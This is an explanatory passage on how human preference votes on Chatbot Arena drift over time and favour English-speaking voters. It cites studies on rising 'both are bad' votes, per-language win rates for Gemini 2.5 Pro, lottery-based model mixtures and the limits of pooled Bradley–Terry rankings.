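In one case from public chatbot rankings, the raters changed but their comparisons didn't. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 between models whose versions never changed.

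For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the share won by the stronger model showed no trend. Voters had raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing which answer they preferred.

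This is close to a pure level shift, so its only effect on a model trained on the comparisons would be to leave fewer of them to learn from. But a developer who trained on the "both are bad" votes would mix a lenient standard from 2023 with a stricter one from 2024. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from votes on other models and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

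The most likely explanation is that the voters changed, because the same voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address, also grew harsher. But the data contain only labels for features such as language and difficulty, not the prompts themselves. Visitors may have started asking harder questions in ways these labels miss.

### One winner for several languages

A single ranking can also serve some voters worse than others. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues (2026) studied votes cast on the same platform between April and July 2025, covering 23 models, and grouped them by prompt language. English prompts accounted for 71% of the votes in the four languages examined. Bradley–Terry scores follow each model's average win rate over the whole pool (its Borda count), so a group this large can dominate a ranking.

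Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won overall. For each language, the researchers then calculated its win rate against the opponent that did best against it. A rate near 50% means that no model clearly beats Gemini. As a rough benchmark, the last column below gives the rate expected by chance if Gemini were evenly matched with all 22 opponents and the votes were spread equally over the pairs.

| Language | Votes | Votes per pair of models | Gemini's lowest win rate | Expected if evenly matched |
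|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 103 | 48.7% | 41% |
| Polish | 4,842 | 19 | 47.8% | 30% |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 10 | 33.3% | 26% |
| Russian | 3,530 | 14 | 28.6% | 28% |

Russian speakers preferred another model to Gemini in 71% of votes, which is what we would expect if Gemini were no better or worse than its rivals. When each of 22 win rates depends on about 14 votes, the lowest will be far below 50% by chance. The data therefore give little reason to call Gemini the best model for Russian prompts, and they don't prove that another model is better.

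The researchers suggest choosing at random among several models, with probabilities set to protect the worst-served group. A mixture of four models raised the lowest of the four figures to 43.9% and lowered the English figure to 45.2%. Averaging over four models also reduces the effect of chance, which probably explains part of the gain, but such mixtures helped the worst-served groups on votes set aside for testing too.

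*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences in the same public dataset. When the researchers fitted a separate ranking for each language family, the five models that ranked highest overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok-4, one of the five, ranked last of 52 models for Afro-Asiatic languages.

Small groups make these rankings unreliable too. In Italian creative writing, voters compared Llama 4 with GPT-4.1 Mini and o3 with a version of Amazon's Nova, but never compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The Bradley–Terry model still ranked all four in a single order. Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel against an opposing vote on the same pair of models. Groups that didn't differ at all would produce the same 72% if every voter preferred the stronger model with probability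 64%.

Pooling votes across languages is less of a problem for a reward model than for a public ranking. The ranking gives each AI system a single score, while a reward model takes the prompt as input and can learn that Russian and English speakers prefer different answers. It can't adjust for voter differences that the prompt doesn't reveal, such as age or politics. A developer who uses an overall ranking to decide which model to release applies the majority's preference to every language.
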